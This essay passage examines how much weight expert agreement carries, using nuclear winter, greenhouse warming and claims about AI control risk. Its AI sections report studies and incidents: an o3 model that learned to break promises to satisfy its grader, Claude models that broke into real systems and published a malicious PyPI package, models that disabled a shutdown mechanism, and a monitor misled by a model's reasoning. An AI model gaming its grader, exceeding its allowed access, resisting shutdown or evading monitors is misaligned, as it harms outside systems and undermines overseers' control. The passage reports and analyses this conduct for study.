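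The second case is nuclear winter, the idea that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and chill the Earth. In 1983 an American team that included the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that a large nuclear war could push temperatures in continental interiors far below freezing. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the Soviet Academy of Sciences' computing centre in Moscow, also found severe cooling. The agreement seemed impressive because the scientists came from rival superpowers.

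The Soviet result was much less independent than it looked. Aleksandrov had worked with climate modellers in the United States, and the atmospheric part of his model was a simplified version of one that Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa had developed in Los Angeles. The main problem, however, is that Aleksandrov and Stenchikov relied largely on American assumptions about the amount of smoke, so their work was a poor check on that. Despite the borrowing, it was a real check on whether winds and oceans would prevent the cooling, because the Soviet model covered the whole globe and included a simple ocean, while Sagan's team used a different kind of model that represented the atmosphere as a single vertical column.

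Later research showed how much the forecast depended on the details. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, using a better American model, found milder and shorter cooling, which became known as "nuclear autumn". In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues found that smoke from a full-scale war could rise high enough to stay up for years, cooling the planet by 7 or 8 °C on average. Scientists still disagree about how much smoke the fires would produce. There has been no nuclear war to test the forecast, perhaps partly because people feared nuclear winter.

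The third case, greenhouse warming, turned out best for the forecasters. Svante Arrhenius, Guy Callendar and Gilbert Plass each calculated how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Callendar knew of Arrhenius's work and Plass knew of both men's work, so the three were not independent discoverers. But Callendar and Plass each redid the calculation with new data or methods.

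| Author | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | 5 to 6 °C | A calculation by hand, using measurements of infrared radiation from the Moon |
| Callendar, 1938 | 2 °C | Better data on how gases absorb heat, and temperature records from weather stations |
| Plass, 1956 | 3.6 °C | More detailed absorption data and an electronic computer |

In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the world by about 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. The world has already warmed by more than 1 °C since the late nineteenth century.

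For much of the time between Arrhenius and Plass, most experts thought the theory was wrong. In 1900 the physicist Knut Ångström reported a laboratory experiment suggesting that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed nearly all the heat it could, so adding more would make little difference. Many meteorologists accepted this, overlooking the thin, cold air high in the atmosphere, where extra carbon dioxide still reduces the heat that escapes to space. The sceptics shared an error of the kind Seeman described, and a poll of meteorologists in 1930 would probably have been evidence against a claim that turned out to be true.

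The three men agreed about the warming but not about whether it was a danger. Arrhenius, a Swede, looked forward to a milder climate, and Callendar thought the extra heat would help northern agriculture and hold back the return of the glaciers. Only Plass came close to a warning, when he wrote that carbon dioxide might become a serious problem within several generations.

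## Direct evidence and the weight left to agreement

Nobody now needs to count how many scientists agreed with Arrhenius, because others have since measured the warming. Direct evidence *screens off* indirect evidence, such as agreement, when the indirect evidence then adds little or nothing. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that it is raining, and three people separately tell you that it is. If each report has a likelihood ratio of 3, together they raise the chance of rain to 87 per cent, a gain of 67 percentage points. Then you look out of the window and see rain, which has a likelihood ratio of, say, 1,000. Seeing the rain would have raised the chance from 20 to 99.6 per cent without the reports. Adding them raises it to 99.99 per cent, a gain of less than half a percentage point.

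People can now check some of the six component claims of the AI control concern against working AI systems. Others still rest mainly on argument, so agreement about them is still worth considering. Similarly, looking out of the window shows whether it is raining now but not whether the river will flood next week, so three hydrologists who expect a flood are still worth hearing.

### Goals pursued in unwanted ways

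The third claim, that a machine may fulfil its goal in unwanted ways, is the easiest to check. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and the model becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that only seeks a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

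To tell them apart, the team trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set the preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish a coding task. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke its promise.

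| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference affected the later version far more. The same trend appeared in conflicts over trivial points of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, showed little change over the run.

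The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to put satisfying its grader ahead of its developers' interests. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens, because it covers one training run, mostly short coding tasks, and versions of o3 without safety training, which the public does not use.

Wiener's bottle factory pursues a badly stated purpose, whereas o3 picked up a tendency in training that nobody had asked for. Crediting Wiener with predicting that mechanism would be adumbrationism. But the general claim no longer depends on the word of Wiener, or of Weld and Etzioni, since anyone who doubts it can examine the experiment.

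### Models that entered real systems

The evidence for the fourth claim, that switching off or restraining a machine may fail, is more mixed. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, where a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

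In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Yet when researchers showed the evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, they judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1 per cent of it as real.

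Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with changes. Stronger hints that the internet was real did not significantly change what Mythos 5 did, though an unambiguous statement stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped it 90 per cent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

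These results show that instructions can be a weak restraint, but not that the models schemed against their operators, as Good and Vinge imagined a machine might. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon its task. The incidents come closer to Wiener's worry that people may not know when to turn a machine off. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of work, and Anthropic did not find the Opus 4.6 incident, which took place in January, until August.

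In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues found that several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when told not to interfere with it. Omohundro had predicted this kind of behaviour. But the researchers could still stop the models by other means, so the experiment does not show that people could not stop a more capable machine.

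Even direct evidence needs interpretation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had described their surroundings as simulated. Six weeks later, the company concluded from the same transcripts that the models' reasoning had been biased and their behaviour reckless. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

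### Claims that still rest partly on argument

The first claim, that machines may surpass people, is already true of many particular tasks, so expert agreement adds nothing there. Good's expectation that machines will surpass people at every intellectual activity is still a forecast. Progress towards that point is also becoming harder to track. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. They work with METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems.

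Those abilities matter for the second claim, that self-improvement may make the change sudden. AI developers can observe how much their models speed up their research, but outsiders mostly cannot. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators private data and then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's account of what it saw. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Neither document can settle whether faster research will lead to an explosion like the one Good described.

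The sixth claim, that precautions should begin now, depends on costs and values as well as facts. The incidents strengthen the case for isolating tests properly, which is inexpensive. They provide much less evidence about whether developers should slow down.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers a serious sceptical reading. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like "a separate species". Narayanan and Kapoor present this as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. As a review in Jotwell explains, they distinguish inventing a technology from turning it into useful products and from getting people to adopt them. Adoption is slow, which gives institutions time to adjust.

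Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the usual scenario in which a machine causes disaster by following its orders too literally. They argue that a system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that a system with this flaw would fail at that stage. They restated their position in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they stress that they do not mean to trivialise the work of adapting to AI. For both catastrophic and more diffuse risks, they recommend resilience, the capacity to adapt as problems appear.

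The 2026 incidents fit this reading quite well. Their immediate cause was an ordinary configuration error. Anthropic ran the tests without its usual security safeguards, and found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Its newer models also did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5. The exact rates are uncertain, partly because the models that misbehaved correctly treated the situation as fake. Still, engineers make most technologies safer by finding faults and reducing them.

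The evidence gives less support to the idea that dangerous faults will show up early. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One of its monitors would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the figure rose to about 50 per cent. Højmark and colleagues raise the more general problem that a model that tries to please graders may do well on safety tests for the wrong reason. Good behaviour in minor jobs would then be a poor guide to behaviour in major ones. Slow adoption may also offer less protection inside AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research as soon as they have it.

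A sceptic can reply that the damage was small enough to learn from. Anthropic believes that all fifteen systems that installed the malicious package belonged to security companies, which were deliberately checking new software in isolated environments. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether later failures will also be small and visible enough for people to correct in time, which no one can determine from today's incidents.

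### Similar findings at several laboratories

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all acknowledged that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. This looks like a new kind of multiple, one of observations instead of ideas. If the four companies observed this behaviour independently in separately trained models, it would be unlikely to be a quirk of one model.

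The discoveries were not independent. OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Meta announced its own incident in early August and compared it to the earlier ones in a statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google learned of its case in late July but did not think it required public disclosure. The Google incident happened in May, however, so news from the other companies could not have influenced what the model did.

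The shared tester is a bigger problem. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models were all in tests with Irregular, a security start-up. Kerns (2026) reports the same of Google's in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) concludes that the early cases were "one story about a single point of failure".

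That explains well how models got onto the internet, at least where the tester had misconfigured the exercise. OpenAI's case may differ, since Anthropic's July post describes OpenAI's models as having broken out of an isolated environment. The explanation is less complete for what the models did once online, which also depended on how each company had trained them. But the models were following instructions to attack something, so even a model that respected every limit it recognised might have attacked a real target by mistake. To learn whether the Meta and Google models also disregarded signs that their targets were real, researchers would need to test them with experiments like those Anthropic ran on Claude.

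One case does not depend on Irregular. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model again took unauthorised actions. This makes it harder to blame everything on one company's mistake, but Mythos 5 is also the model that did worst in Anthropic's own simulation of the exercise.

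The research has common sources too. Højmark and colleagues come from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. They took a technique that Anthropic had published and tried it on models from Redwood Research, another safety group. They also thank Tim Hua, whose name appears on a METR review of Anthropic's safety claims. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a blind spot in METR's methods could affect its view of all four.

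Shared tests are a bigger worry than shared training methods, because a badly designed test could produce the same result at every company whatever the models were like. If reinforcement learning teaches models to please graders, similar results at several companies would be repeated observations of a real effect, although they would be weak evidence about systems trained in other ways. The most informative next result would therefore come from a different developer's model, a different tester and a task that does not involve hacking.

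A list of incidents also leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong. The three incidents Anthropic reported in July involved six runs out of about 141,000. These figures do not give a reliable rate of misbehaviour, because many of the other runs may never have reached the internet. Still, they illustrate how the fourth premise applies to observations as well as opinions.

### From a confirmed claim to a forecast

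The fifth claim is that the outcome may be catastrophic, and confirming one of the other claims does not confirm it. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps: advanced machines pursue their goals in unwanted ways, people fail to restrain them, and the failure grows into a disaster before anyone can correct it. As an invented example, say the first step has a 60 per cent chance, the second has a 30 per cent chance if the first happens, and the third has a 20 per cent chance if both do. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 3.6 per cent. If new evidence made the first step certain and left the other chances unchanged, the total would rise to 6 per cent, making catastrophe considerably more likely but still improbable. Experiments on today's models do not make even the first step certain for much more capable ones.

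Agreement among experts can still count as evidence about the remaining steps, because nobody can yet observe them. But experts who cite the same incidents rely on shared evidence, and someone who has read the incident reports already has most of it. The experts add their judgement of how much we can infer from the incidents about future systems.

Reassuring evidence about today's models has the same limitation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than their training or safeguards. They also found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review for METR was fairly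 brief and relied only on Anthropic's report, so it is not strong independent confirmation. Even if its conclusion is right, it applies to the models of July 2026, and the limits on ability that it depends on are changing fastest.
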